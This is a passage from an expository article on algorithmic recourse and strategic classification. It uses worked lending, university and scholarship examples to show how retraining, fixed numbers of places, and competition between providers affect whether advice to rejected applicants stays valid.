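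| Improvement, lender retrains | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.433 |
| Improvement, lender commits | 0.867 | 0.227 | 0.233 |

Committing is worth four times as much to the lender when applicants improve (0.060 instead of 0.015), and it lowers applicants' payoff by twice as much. That payoff excludes any lasting benefit of being a better borrower, which could outweigh the extra effort.

The committed threshold is the same in both cases only because scores are evenly distributed and the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for a provider that minimises errors and uses a single score. When applicants improve, the best threshold is at least as high as it would be if they didn't adapt, and no higher than if they only manipulated their scores. The proof assumes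 that people who reach a score repay as often as people who had it all along. Opening extra credit lines to raise a credit score would break that assumption.

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), applicants choose between manipulating, improving and doing nothing. Improving is harder than manipulating, but it tends to raise the score further and always makes the applicant qualified. Applicants just below the threshold prefer to take a chance on manipulation. Those further below it choose to improve if that isn't too hard, because manipulation is unlikely to raise their scores enough.

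Under a long list of conditions, a firm that anticipates how applicants will respond sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. Fewer unqualified applicants get in by manipulating, and where improvement is easy enough, more applicants, both qualified and unqualified, improve and get in. But the number of qualified applicants who get in by manipulating also rises, because the higher threshold excludes them unless they act. The paper presents the stricter threshold as guiding applicants in a desirable direction. That description is accurate for those who improve, but qualified people who have to manipulate their scores bear the same burden that Milli and colleagues describe.

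When applicants can game some features while improving others, the provider also has to decide which changes to reward. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) studies this case with a classifier that sees only the values applicants report.

### Advice that retraining cancels

Most of these results come from strategic classification. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to recourse. If many people follow a provider's recommendations, the provider's data change, and the retrained model may reject those same people.

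Suppose the lender that starts with a threshold of 0.67 tells rejected applicants to reach that score, and they do so by manipulation. The lender loses money on them, raises the threshold to 0.68, and rejects them if they apply again. With a starting threshold of 0.77, the same kind of advice would still be valid after retraining.

König and colleagues call recourse *performatively valid* if the retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted after they followed the advice. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. Advice stays valid if retraining doesn't change the model, but it can also stay valid if the model does change, for example by becoming more lenient.

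In one example, a company hiring software engineers uses a model that gives applicants higher scores for a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A retrained model will still give higher scores for the degree, because earning it teaches people to program. GitHub activity is mostly a result of skill, and if many applicants follow advice to increase it by using tools that fake it, the retrained model will stop counting it.

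They prove that advice stays valid if knowing what a person did to follow it adds no information about their qualification beyond their new features. Advice to change a feature that is only a result of being qualified can fail this test. Advice can also fail it when such a feature merely influences which advice a person gets.

The paper then tests three methods on simulated applicants. The standard least-effort advice often became invalid after retraining. A version that accounts for how changing one feature affects others often failed too, because it still aims only to change the prediction. The third method aims to make the person qualified, so it recommends changing only the causes of qualification. Its advice remained valid in a wide range of settings.

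A provider could instead honour its old advice after changing its rule. This would cost the provider little if the advice led to real improvement. If the advice led to manipulation, the lender in the example would lose about 0.29 on each person it had advised to reach 0.67. A provider that intends to honour its advice therefore has a financial reason to recommend only changes that make people better borrowers.

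## When the number of places is fixed

A lender can honour its old advice if it is willing to lose money on some loans, but a university with 200 places can't admit all 300 people who reach the score it told them to aim for. The university's advice can fail even if it never retrains its model, because the people who follow the advice raise the threshold for one another.

Suppose five people with scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 apply for two scholarships that a foundation awards each year. The foundation picks the top two, so the threshold is 80, and it tells the other three to reach 80. All three do. The next year all five apply again, with scores of 90, 80, 80, 80 and 80, so four people tie for the second scholarship. If the foundation draws lots, each of the four has a 25% chance. The three who followed the advice raised their scores by a total of 60 points, but the number of scholarships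 did not increase.

As long as the same five people compete, advice can help one of them win a scholarship only if another loses one. If the foundation advises only the person with 70 points, and gives a target of 81, that person gets a scholarship and the person with 80 points loses theirs.

### Repeated rounds

*Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulates this problem with 100 applicants, ten places per round and 50 rounds. After each round, accepted applicants leave, rejected applicants learn the easiest way to reach the latest threshold, and between eight and twelve newcomers arrive. The paper measures *recourse reliability*, the share of applicants accepted among those who reached the previous round's threshold and so expect to get in.

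In the simplest version, a rejected applicant either follows the advice exactly or does nothing. Reliability tended to fall over time in every setting. It was close to zero when applicants had at least about a 50% chance of following the advice and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. This is expected, because at 50% about 45 of the 90 people rejected in the first round would follow the advice, and the next round has only ten places.

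The threshold hardly moved in most of these runs. People who aim exactly for it end up tied there, so a provider that watches only its threshold could miss the problem.

When applicants could overshoot the advice or fall short of it, the threshold moved more. It fell when there were fewer newcomers than places, so the advice was reliable but some people had worked harder than necessary. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that providers tell applicants the estimated chance that their advice will still work. A follow-up paper, *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), found that people who start further behind spend more effort per success.

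One remedy is to tell people to aim above the last threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) trained a program by trial and error to choose such a target in a simulation where applicants can fail or give up. Advice to reach the last threshold had a reliability of about 0.4. Higher targets could raise this above 0.9, but fewer people reached them, and fewer still when the advice had to hold for five rounds instead of one.

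### When the scoring rule changes too

In these simulations, the scoring formula stays the same and only the threshold moves. A provider that also refits its formula can make things harder for applicants. *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider that labels its top applicants as positive examples and everyone else as negative, then retrains on those labels. An applicant who improves a lot but still misses out becomes a negative example with a strong profile, which makes the next model stricter.

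Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, go further and let the advice change direction as the formula changes. Their provider has no data on who turned out well. It looks for the weights that give its selected group the highest average score, with a penalty on large weights. Each round has four steps:

1. The provider chooses its weights and selects a fixed share of the applicants, those with the highest scores.
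2. It tells the rejected applicants which changes would raise their scores most efficiently.
3. They make some of those changes, while the selected applicants stay as they are.
4. The provider recalculates its weights from everyone's new features, and the cycle repeats.

The best weights are proportional to the average profile of the selected group. If the selected applicants are on average 1 standard deviation above the mean in grades and 0.5 above it in test scores, grades count twice as much as test scores. The currently selected applicants therefore determine both the score needed for selection and what other applicants should work on.

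If applicants make the smallest change that reaches the threshold, the recourse cost is

(gap to the threshold)² / (2 × (weight on changeable features)²).

Someone twice as far from the threshold faces four times the cost. Halving the weight on the features people can change also quadruples the cost, and if that weight is zero, nobody who misses the threshold has recourse.

### Recourse equilibrium

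For the repeated version, Yang and Zhu replace this smallest change with a choice of effort. Applicants like higher scores and dislike effort, which becomes more costly as they approach a ceiling, such as the maximum mark in a test. Write X for everyone's features and Φ(X) for their features after one more round. A *recourse equilibrium* is a fixed point of this process, a set of features X* for which

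Φ(X*) = X*.

At such a point, another round of selection and advice changes nothing. This can happen in two ways:

- In a *structural* equilibrium, the provider puts no weight on anything applicants can change, so it has no useful advice to give.
- In an *effort-suppressed* equilibrium, the advice would still raise people's scores, but every rejected applicant finds it too costly to follow.

With Yang and Zhu's cost function, applicants stop trying before they reach the maximum score. The first bit of effort has a marginal cost of θ divided by the points still available, where θ is a constant. If θ is 1 and each point is worth 0.1 to an applicant, further effort isn't worthwhile once only ten points remain. On a test marked out of 340, everyone still rejected would have at least 330, and the provider would select as many people as it did at the start.

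Yang and Zhu illustrate the process with applicants to graduate school. Applicants' grade point average (GPA) is fixed, but they can raise their score on the GRE, an admissions test with a maximum score of 340. At first both count towards selection, and over the first 20 rounds the rejected applicants raise their GRE scores. Their progress then slows as they approach the maximum. By round 40 the boundary between selected and rejected applicants has tilted, so selection depends more on GPA and less on the GRE.

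In the paper's simulation, GRE scores become less spread out over time, while the difference in GPA, which nobody could change, persists. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that competition for places can amplify initial disparities. Yang and Zhu also state that the gap between the groups widens whenever the selected group's average profile moves further than the rejected group's, but this is true only if the selected group's average moves away from the rejected group's. It can move closer if people with low GPAs get in on their GRE scores. The paper also does not prove that the process always settles down, and a small change in who comes last among the selected can abruptly change the weights.

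### Applicants who anticipate one another

A recourse equilibrium resembles performative stability in that the rule suits the population it has produced, but it also requires that applicants have stopped responding. It is not a Nash equilibrium among forward-looking players, because neither the applicants nor the provider looks ahead. Yang and Zhu's applicants value a higher score under the current weights for its own sake, without considering whether it will get them in or what their competitors are doing.

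The five scholarship applicants show how much foresight matters. Suppose a scholarship is worth 1 and each extra point costs 0.02. Reaching 80 costs the three rejected applicants 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so all of them will try if they think it guarantees a scholarship. If each has only a 25% chance, the expected value of trying is 0.25, so the two with costs of 0.4 and 0.6 lose on average.

Now suppose the applicants understand the competition, and each can follow the advice or ignore it. In the only Nash equilibrium, the person with 70 points follows it alone and has a 50% chance. The person with 60 points would have a one in three chance by also following the advice, which isn't worth a cost of 0.4. Telling applicants how many others have received the same advice could therefore prevent some of the waste.

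Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, analyse an equilibrium in which every applicant takes account of everyone else's effort. Their model comes from the study of strategic classification and contests, so the school gives no advice. In equilibrium, the school admits the same people it would have admitted if nobody had made an effort. Successful applicants work just hard enough that nobody below them finds it worthwhile to overtake them, and the rest make no effort. In Yang and Zhu's model, by contrast, only the rejected applicants make an effort.

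A school can reduce the pressure on applicants by admitting people partly at random. In the paper's main numerical example, there are places for a fifth of the applicants and a place is worth 1. Under its formulas, applicants' average payoff is 0.07 if the school takes the top fifth, 0.14 if it draws lots among the top half, and 0.20 if it draws lots among all applicants. However, the students it admits by lottery have lower scores on average than the top fifth.

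### Choosing whom to advise and how high to aim

A provider that expects its advice to move the threshold can plan for it. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, models a provider that keeps its scoring formula fixed and decides, for each rejected applicant, whether to recommend recourse and what target score to set. The model caps each applicant's effort at a fixed amount and assumes that everyone who gets a recommendation follows it with the least effort possible. The provider then ranks the whole population again, including the people it accepted the first time, and accepts the same share as before.

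Jabbari defines validity and cost as averages over everyone the provider initially rejected:

- V is the probability that such a person gets in after the threshold has moved.
- C is the average amount such a person spends on recourse, including attempts that fail.

The provider minimises C − λV, where a larger λ gives more weight to getting people in. Both averages include people who receive no advice, so V differs from Fonseca and colleagues' reliability, which covers only people who followed the advice they were given. The scholarship example shows the difference, with cost measured in points.

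| Advice | Reliability | V | C | Original winners who keep a scholarship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All three aim for 80 | 25% | 25% | 20 | 1.25 on average |
| Only the person with 70 aims for 81 | 100% | 33% | 3.7 | 1 |
| Those with 70 and 60 aim for 91 | 100% | 67% | 17.3 | 0 |

Advising one person takes less effort and is more effective than advising all three. With two places for five applicants, V can't exceed 67%, and reaching that level means replacing both original winners.

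The best policy is hard to calculate because acceptance is all or nothing, so a slight change in the advice usually has no effect on who gets in but sometimes has a large one. Jabbari's algorithm replaces each yes-or-no outcome with a probability that rises smoothly with the score, which lets it calculate how far the threshold moves when the advice changes. Suppose a change would lift three more people over the current threshold, and raising the threshold by 0.01 would exclude one person. The threshold then has to rise by about 0.03 to keep the number of people accepted the same. The algorithm accounts for this effect in each of 500 adjustments to the advice, then converts the probabilities of recommending recourse into yes-or-no decisions.

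### Results on six datasets

Jabbari tested the method on two synthetic datasets and four real ones: Adult and ACSIncome, which concern income, and German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, which concern borrowers. The standard setting has places for 40% of people and a budget of 0.75, roughly enough to change one numerical feature by three quarters of a standard deviation. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the people are realistic but the costs of changing their features are assumed.

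When all applicants were told to aim for the original threshold, they put in effort but hardly any of them got in. This is almost inevitable in the model because the people accepted in the first round are still competing, nearly all of them score above the old threshold, and they fill nearly all the places.

Higher targets worked better. A single target for everyone often achieved low and moderate levels of validity at the lowest cost, while personal targets achieved the highest validity at a higher cost. With λ at 3, the average cost was 0.695 to 0.745 for people with personal targets, close to the whole budget, and 0.507 to 0.576 for those with a common target.

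The table gives results for the personal targets. In the first, second and fourth rows the provider also chooses whom to advise.

| Dataset | λ | Change | Validity | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 10 | Budget rises from 0.25 to 1.5 | 9.6% to 51.4% | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| Synthetic Curved | 30 | Share of people accepted rises from 20% to 60% | 7.1% to 26.3% | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Synthetic Curved | 3 | Provider advises everyone eligible instead of a selection | 13.9% to 14.4% | 0.148 to 0.223 |
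| German Credit | 30 | Share who follow the advice rises from 50% to 100% | 20.9% to 31.2% | 0.246 to 0.493 |

In the ACSIncome case, a common target achieved about the same validity as personal ones at the larger budget, with a cost of 0.61 instead of 1.11. The third row shows the value of choosing whom to advise, since extending the same targets to everyone eligible raised the average cost by half, and nearly all the extra effort went into attempts that failed. In the German Credit case, validity was two thirds as high when only half the people followed the advice as when everyone did, so each follower had a better chance when others ignored it.

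The choice of recipients can also favour one group, and nothing in the provider's objective discourages this. On the Adult data with λ at 3, the provider recommended recourse to 83.9% of eligible men and 66.7% of eligible women. It raised men's chance of acceptance by about 23 percentage points and women's by about 11.

The objective also leaves out the people who lose their places, as Jabbari acknowledges. The results imply that if 51.4% of the people initially rejected get in, they make up about 31% of the population. They then displace about 77% of the people accepted in the first round, so a provider could hardly present the outcome to all its applicants as a success.

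Compared with Fonseca and colleagues' simulation, Yang and Zhu's model adds a scoring rule that changes with the applicants, and Jabbari's adds a provider that plans for the shift in the threshold and can leave some people without advice. But Jabbari's model covers only one round and assumes that no newcomers arrive.

### The target a self-interested provider prefers

Jabbari's provider looks ahead, as a Stackelberg leader does, but its only aim is to help the people it rejected. *Threshold Recourse for Dynamic Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2024) considers a university that has its own interest in maximizing the total score of the students it admits.

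In the paper's example, six newcomers with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 apply each year for two university places. Rejected applicants can try once more the following year. A place is worth 1, and each 0.1 of improvement costs 0.2. If the university gives the four rejected applicants a target score of 0.75, three of them will find it worth reaching, but there won't be enough places for them.

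The university can make its advice valid by naming a target that takes too much effort to reach for most of the people it advises. With a target of 0.81, only two people follow the advice, and with 0.9 only one does. If scores have a maximum, there may be no target high enough. The first row and the last column below follow from the example, assuming that people who get no advice don't change.

| Target | Who gets the places | University's payoff | Reapplicants' total payoff | All applicants' total payoff |
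|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Newcomers with 0.8 and 0.7 | 1.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.81 | Two reapplicants | 1.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | One reapplicant and the newcomer with 0.8 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The university prefers the target of 0.9, and the reapplicants as a group prefer 0.81. Segal and colleagues conclude that requiring advice to be valid and easy to carry out isn't enough, because someone still has to decide whose interests it should serve.

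They don't count the newcomers' payoffs, and counting them changes the comparison. Two people get places whatever the target is, so any effort lowers the applicants' total payoff unless the improvement is worth something in itself. Valid advice benefits the university and the reapplicants but harms the newcomers it displaces, unless they can find a place at another university.

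## Two providers facing the same applicant

A newcomer who loses a place at one university may have applied to another, and most people who want a loan can ask more than one bank. In the 2023 version of their paper, Olckers and Walsh added a second provider to their model. Each lender decides whether to accept an applicant, reject them or offer recourse, knowing that its rival faces the same choice.

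### The game

In the 2023 model, recourse tests applicants without improving them. A profitable applicant earns the lender 1 if accepted, and an unprofitable one costs it 1. Two numbers describe what happens after an offer of recourse:

- u is the probability that a profitable applicant continues with the application. Those who continue can always meet the conditions, but some find the extra steps too much trouble.
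- m is the probability that an unprofitable applicant gets through. These applicants always try, so m measures how easy the process is to manipulate.

If the applicant is profitable with probability p, a lone lender expects to earn

A = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from accepting,

R = pu − (1 − p)m from offering recourse,

and nothing from rejecting.

Both lenders estimate the same p and choose at the same time. The applicant prefers acceptance to recourse and recourse to rejection, so a lender that offers recourse loses the applicant if its rival accepts. If both lenders make the same choice, the applicant is equally likely to pick either. The table shows one lender's payoff when u is 0.5, m is 0.2 and p is 0.6, which makes A 0.20 and R 0.22.

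| | Rival accepts | Rival offers recourse | Rival rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | A/2 = 0.10 | A = 0.20 | A = 0.20 |
| **Offer recourse** | 0 | R/2 = 0.11 | R = 0.22 |
| **Reject** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lone lender faces the payoffs in the last column, so it offers recourse. With two lenders, accepting is always better than rejecting at this p, so neither expects the other to reject. Only the first two columns then matter, and in both, accepting has a higher payoff than offering recourse. The only Nash equilibrium is for both lenders to accept, and the applicant gets an unconditional loan that a lone lender would have refused.

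### The cutoffs

With these values of u and m, a lone lender rejects applicants below m/(u + m) ≈ 0.286, where R is negative. It offers recourse up to (1 − m)/(2 − u − m) ≈ 0.615, where A overtakes R, and accepts everyone above that. Without recourse, it would accept everyone above 0.5.

A rival doesn't change how a lender treats applicants below 0.5. Accepting them loses money, so both lenders choose between recourse and rejection. Sharing the applicant halves R but doesn't change whether it is positive, so the lenders still reject only applicants below 0.286.

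Above 0.5, a lender that expects its rival to offer recourse can share R or take the whole of A by accepting. It accepts if

2p − 1 > ½ × [pu − (1 − p)m],

which means that p is above (2 − m)/(4 − u − m) = 1.8/3.3 ≈ 0.545. If it expects its rival to accept, it accepts too, because half of A is better than nothing.

| Estimated profitability p | One lender | Two lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.286 | Rejects | Both reject |
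| 0.286 to 0.5 | Offers recourse | Both offer recourse |
| 0.5 to 0.545 | Offers recourse | Both accept or both offer recourse |
| 0.545 to 0.615 | Offers recourse | Both accept |
| Above 0.615 | Accepts | Both accept |

With one lender, recourse again harms applicants just above the old cutoff, between 0.5 and 0.615. With competition, those above 0.545, about three fifths of that range, are accepted again. The paper's proof covers only cases with a single equilibrium, so it doesn't establish what happens to applicants between 0.5 and 0.545.

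### What the lenders would prefer

The payoffs also show when the lenders would prefer not to compete. The results under this heading follow from the table but are not in the paper.

When p is between 0.545 and 0.615, the lenders are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. At p = 0.6, each earns 0.10 when both accept the applicant, and would earn 0.11 if both offered recourse. But if only one offers recourse, its rival can accept the applicant and earn 0.20.

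Lenders that meet repeatedly might escape the dilemma. Suppose applicants with p = 0.6 keep arriving, and each lender offers recourse until its rival accepts someone outright, after which both always accept outright. A lender that accepts outright first gains 0.09 once but loses 0.01 on every later applicant. The arrangement therefore holds if each lender values the next applicant at least 90% as much as the present one. At p = 0.56, the threshold is only 40%. Each lender also has to see what the other offered, so a rule requiring them to publish their terms might help them sustain the arrangement.

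When p is between 0.5 and 0.545, the lenders don't need to punish each other to sustain recourse. Neither gains by departing from what it expects the other to do, whether that is offering recourse or accepting the applicant. Both lenders earn more when both offer recourse, but the applicant is better off when both accept. A lender offers recourse if it thinks its rival will do so with probability at least A/(R − A). This threshold is 32% at p = 0.52 and 82% at p = 0.54, so near the top of the range even a slight suspicion that the rival will accept can end recourse.

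More lenders make recourse harder to sustain. If all N lenders offer recourse, each earns R/N, but any one of them could earn all of A by accepting the applicant instead. They therefore all accept once p exceeds (N − m)/(2N − u − m). This cutoff is 0.528 for three lenders and 0.508 for ten, and it approaches the old cutoff of 0.5 as the number of lenders grows.

A lender may find it hard to learn what its rivals are doing. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that use the same screening algorithm and so see the same score for each candidate. Candidates with several offers choose at random, as in Olckers and Walsh's game. Baek and colleagues find that a firm generally can't infer from its own hiring records how many rivals are pursuing a candidate. In a simplified case, a firm needed hundreds of observations to tell which of two groups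 of applicants was better to pursue.

Their firms can interview only a limited number of people. Someone with a 90% chance of passing every firm's interview is worth 0.45 to each of two firms that pursue them, while an uncontested candidate with a 50% chance is worth 0.5, so the firms do better by pursuing different people. Olckers and Walsh's lenders have no such limit, so neither has a reason to leave a profitable applicant to the other.

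### If the lenders disagree

So far both lenders have had the same estimate of p. That may be a fair approximation if both buy their scores from the same company, but lenders often reach different conclusions from the same application. Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2024) describe in *Searching for Approval* how this can happen with American mortgages. For example, a lender may be unable to reach an applicant's manager to confirm the applicant's income.

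A rival's decision contains information about the applicant. If one lender accepts an applicant and the other doesn't, the one that accepted may have made a mistake. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, by analogy with auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

An invented example shows how this affects recourse. Half of all applicants are profitable. Each lender gets its own report on each applicant, and the two lenders' reports are independent among applicants of the same type. A report is good for 65% of profitable applicants and 35% of unprofitable ones, so a good report raises a lender's estimate of p to 0.65 and a bad one lowers it to 0.35. With u and m as before, a lone lender would accept after a good report and offer recourse after a bad one.

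| Reports | Share of applicants | Share of these who are profitable | Outcome with two lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 27% | 77.5% | Both accept |
| One good, one bad | 46% | 50% | One accepts |
| Both bad | 27% | 22.5% | Both reject |

Neither lender now offers recourse. A lender with a bad report still estimates p at 0.35, above the 0.286 at which recourse becomes profitable. But if it offers recourse, only applicants whom its rival also didn't accept will take up the offer. 22.5% of them are profitable, so the offer loses money. Competition therefore causes rejections here, which it never did when both lenders had the same estimate.

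Applicants as a whole still do better than with one lender, because either lender can accept them. The chance of getting a loan rises from 82.5% to 88% for profitable applicants and from 48% to 58% for unprofitable ones. People with two bad reports do worse, including some who are profitable and would have completed the recourse.

If the lenders ignore the winner's curse, they also overestimate the share of their borrowers who are profitable. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) explains that a lender charging the same interest rate as its rival gets half the borrowers who pass both tests but all those who pass its own test and fail its rival's. In the example, each lender estimates that 65% of its borrowers are profitable, but the actual share is 60%.

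### More tests and lower standards

*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) is the classic analysis of this problem. Banks use imperfect, independent tests and compete by announcing interest rates for applicants who pass. With more banks, more applicants pass at least one test, so the average borrower is less creditworthy. If the lenders in the example accept everyone with a good report, the share of profitable borrowers is 65% with one lender, 60% with two and 57% with three.

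Broecker finds that when all banks charge the same rate, each has an incentive to undercut the others to get better borrowers. Applicants go first to the bank with the lowest rate, so it gets everyone who passes its test, and banks with higher rates are left with the applicants it rejected. In the example, a lender that undercut its only rival would raise the share of its borrowers who are profitable from 60% back to 65%, while its rival's share would fall to 50%.

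This makes interest rates hard to settle. Freixas, Hurkens and colleagues write in *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening* that Broecker's model has no equilibrium in which each bank chooses a single rate, so banks have to randomise. Freixas and colleagues dislike this, partly because a bank that had drawn the lowest rate would immediately want to raise it. They show that if the cost of screening rises steeply enough with the number of applicants, there are equilibria in which all banks charge the same rate, because a bank that undercuts its rivals has to screen many more people.

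Lenders may also differ in skill. In He and colleagues' model, every good borrower passes both tests, but each lender detects only some of the bad ones. Suppose half of borrowers are bad, and one lender detects 80% of them while the other detects 50%. Then 20% of all borrowers are bad and pass only the weaker lender's test, while 5% are bad and pass only the stronger lender's. The weaker lender responds by sometimes refusing applicants who passed its own test. A wider gap in skill makes it refuse more often, which weakens competition and raises interest rates.

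A second provider may therefore add less competition than it does in the simple game. If the weaker lender holds back, the stronger one is closer to a lone provider and freer to replace acceptance with recourse. Broader data could help the weaker lender compete. *Information Span in Credit Market Competition* (He, Huang and Parlatore, 2024) finds that the less informed lender suffers less from the winner's curse when data cover more aspects of a borrower, whereas more precise data on the same aspects strengthen the better informed lender.

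### Rejected applicants who try again

*The winner's curse in banking* reports the first empirical evidence that people rejected by one bank apply to others and worsen the pool of applicants that all banks face. It also discusses how shared commercial credit scores reduce this problem, since a bank that uses the same filter as its rivals is less likely to accept someone they have rejected.

Agarwal and colleagues studied American mortgage data that record how many lenders had checked each borrower's credit. Borrowers who had applied to more lenders were less likely to be approved, and those who got a mortgage were less likely to repay it than other borrowers with similar characteristics. The lenders couldn't have been reacting to the earlier applications, because credit bureaus don't disclose recent ones to them. These results fit a market in which lenders catch problems that others miss,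 although people might also search more because they know something unfavourable about themselves.

In Olckers and Walsh's game, an applicant offered recourse by both lenders picks one and cannot then try the other. Suppose instead that unprofitable applicants who fail one lender's test can try the other's, with the same 20% chance of passing. Their chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If profitable applicants continue as often as before, recourse is profitable for two lenders only when p is above 0.36/0.86 ≈ 0.419. When p is between 0.286 and 0.419, recourse is profitable only if just one lender offers it. An applicant in that range could get no offer if each lender leaves it to the other.

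Lenders could avoid some of these mistakes by seeing each other's rejections. *Information disclosure and information acquisition in credit markets* (Siciliani and Eccles, 2024) compares credit registers that record failed applications with registers that don't. In its model, recording them lowers advertised interest rates but gives lenders less reason to invest in better screening, because borrowers avoid a lender whose rejection would count against them elsewhere. The UK's competition authority, concerned about the effect on shopping around, recommended "soft" searches, which let a lender check someone's credit history without leaving a trace.

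When lenders can offer recourse, sharing information could hurt applicants. In the example, 46% of applicants have one good and one bad report, and they get an unconditional loan from whichever lender has the good one. If the lenders pooled their reports, they would know that only half of these applicants were profitable. Accepting them would break even on average, while offering them recourse would earn the lenders a combined 0.15 per applicant, so both lenders would prefer to make them complete recourse first.

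### Applicants who don't compare offers

Competition also depends on applicants finding the better offer. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that each additional mortgage search costs a borrower the equivalent of an extra 0.297 percentage points of interest, or about $30 a month on an average loan. The possibility of rejection further discourages searching. After one lender offers recourse, an applicant may well start paying down debt without checking whether another lender would accept them as they are.

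Suppose half of applicants compare both offers and the rest visit one lender at random. A lender that accepts while its rival offers recourse attracts three quarters of applicants instead of all of them. Acceptance becomes certain at p ≈ 0.565, compared with 0.545 when everyone compares. If nobody compared, the cutoff would be 0.615, as with a single lender. Applicants who don't compare offers still benefit from those who do, because the lenders in this game can't tell the two groups apart.

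### Why the 2026 model is harder to extend

The 2026 version of Olckers and Walsh's paper drops the two-lender game. It leaves open whether competition would reduce the harm to applicants above the old cutoff or give providers more reason to offer recourse to those below it.

In the 2023 game, recourse is a fixed package, and u and m stay the same whatever the rival does. In the 2026 model, the provider chooses the requirement, and an applicant who doesn't meet it gets nothing. With a second provider, the applicant could take that provider's offer instead, so each provider's completion rates depend on both providers' requirements.

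We can still work out a simple version from the paper's numerical example. Suppose both providers have the same estimate of p, and an applicant's personal cost is the same at each. If both offer recourse, applicants take the lower requirement, so each provider gains by asking for slightly less than its rival. At p = 0.6, recourse stays profitable down to the minimum requirement of 0.5, so both providers end up there, whereas a lone provider would ask for 2.69. The lower requirement raises the applicant's chance of completing recourse from 21% to 45%. At p = 0.45, where a lone provider would ask for the maximum of 2.8, the undercutting stops at about 1.94 because recourse is no longer profitable.

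This version fails if the providers have different information. The provider with the lower requirement would then get first pick of the applicants, as the bank with the lowest interest rate does in Broecker's model, and the requirements might never settle.

Applicants may also improve to satisfy one lender and then borrow from another. Someone who pays down a debt becomes a safer borrower for any lender that can see the new balance. A rival could wait for people to complete the first lender's programme and then offer them a better loan. The first lender would lose the productivity gain that made recourse worth offering, unless it could tie the applicant to its own loan.

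A rival also weakens a provider's threat to reject applicants who ignore its offer, because the rival has not committed to rejecting those who are already profitable to accept.

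## Competition over the acceptance threshold

In Olckers and Walsh's game, two lenders consider one applicant at a time and choose whether to accept, reject or offer recourse. Lenders can also compete by publishing a threshold that applies to everyone, and applicants may then raise their scores to meet it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) models two firms that compete this way. Neither firm gives advice, but with a single score and a public threshold, applicants can work out their own recourse.

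### How far a firm can move people

The paper defines a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its rule:

P = the maximum, over all rules f open to the firm, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)).

Here z(u) is person u's current data, z_f(u) is what that data would become under rule f, and dist measures the distance between them. An investigator can get a lower bound on P by observing how people respond to a single rule change, without knowing the firm's aims or its rivals.

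In the earlier lending example, scores run evenly from 0 to 1, applicants will add up to 0.2 to get a loan, and a lone lender sets its threshold at 0.867. If it lowered the threshold to 0.667, people with true scores between 0.667 and 0.867 would stop inflating their scores, and people between 0.467 and 0.667 would start. Each group makes up a fifth of applicants, and its scores would change by 0.1 on average, so the average change across all applicants is 0.04. No other threshold would change scores more, so P is 0.04.

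A lender that could set a separate threshold for each applicant would have more power, because it could set each one at the limit of what that person is willing to do. Personalised recourse gives a provider this kind of control, and applicants' alternatives reduce it. If applicants could get something worth 0.5 elsewhere without effort, they would add at most 0.1 to their scores, and the lone lender's best threshold would fall from 0.867 to 0.767.

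### Why each firm undercuts the other

In the two-firm model, applicants go to the firm that leaves them better off after accounting for the burden of any changes they make. Both firms see the same score and know the probability that a person with a given true score is qualified.

If both lenders in the example set a threshold of 0.867, they share the applicants and earn 0.083 each. If one lowers its threshold to 0.857, everyone who has to inflate a score prefers that lender. By assumption, people who qualify at both without effort also choose the lender with the lower threshold. That lender then serves the whole market and earns 0.166, while its rival earns nothing until it sets an even lower threshold.

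| Both lenders' threshold | Each lender's payoff | Payoff from going 0.01 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.867 | 0.083 | 0.166 |
| 0.767 | 0.076 | 0.149 |
| 0.600 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| 0.533 | 0 | −0.010 |

The process stops at a threshold of 0.533. The lenders then accept everyone with a true score above 0.333, and the average true score of those accepted is 0.667, at which lending breaks even. A lender that lowered its threshold would attract every applicant and lose money, while one that raised it would attract none and still earn nothing. Neither change increases profit, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

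The same process occurs in ordinary markets as *Bertrand competition*, where two firms selling identical products cut their prices until neither makes a profit. The effort a firm demands in this model corresponds to the price.

Hardt and colleagues prove that each firm's performative power is zero in this equilibrium, counting only rules that don't lose it money. If one lender raises its threshold, its applicants go to the other and keep the scores they already have. A lender prepared to lose money for a while to win customers could still get applicants to change their scores. Even in the equilibrium, a fifth of applicants inflate their scores to meet the threshold of 0.533, and the average cost per applicant is 0.1, the same as with one lender.

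### Who gains, and who pays for the defaults

The figures below extend the lending example and are not in the paper.

| | One lender | Two lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.867 | 0.533 |
| Share of applicants accepted | 33% | 67% |
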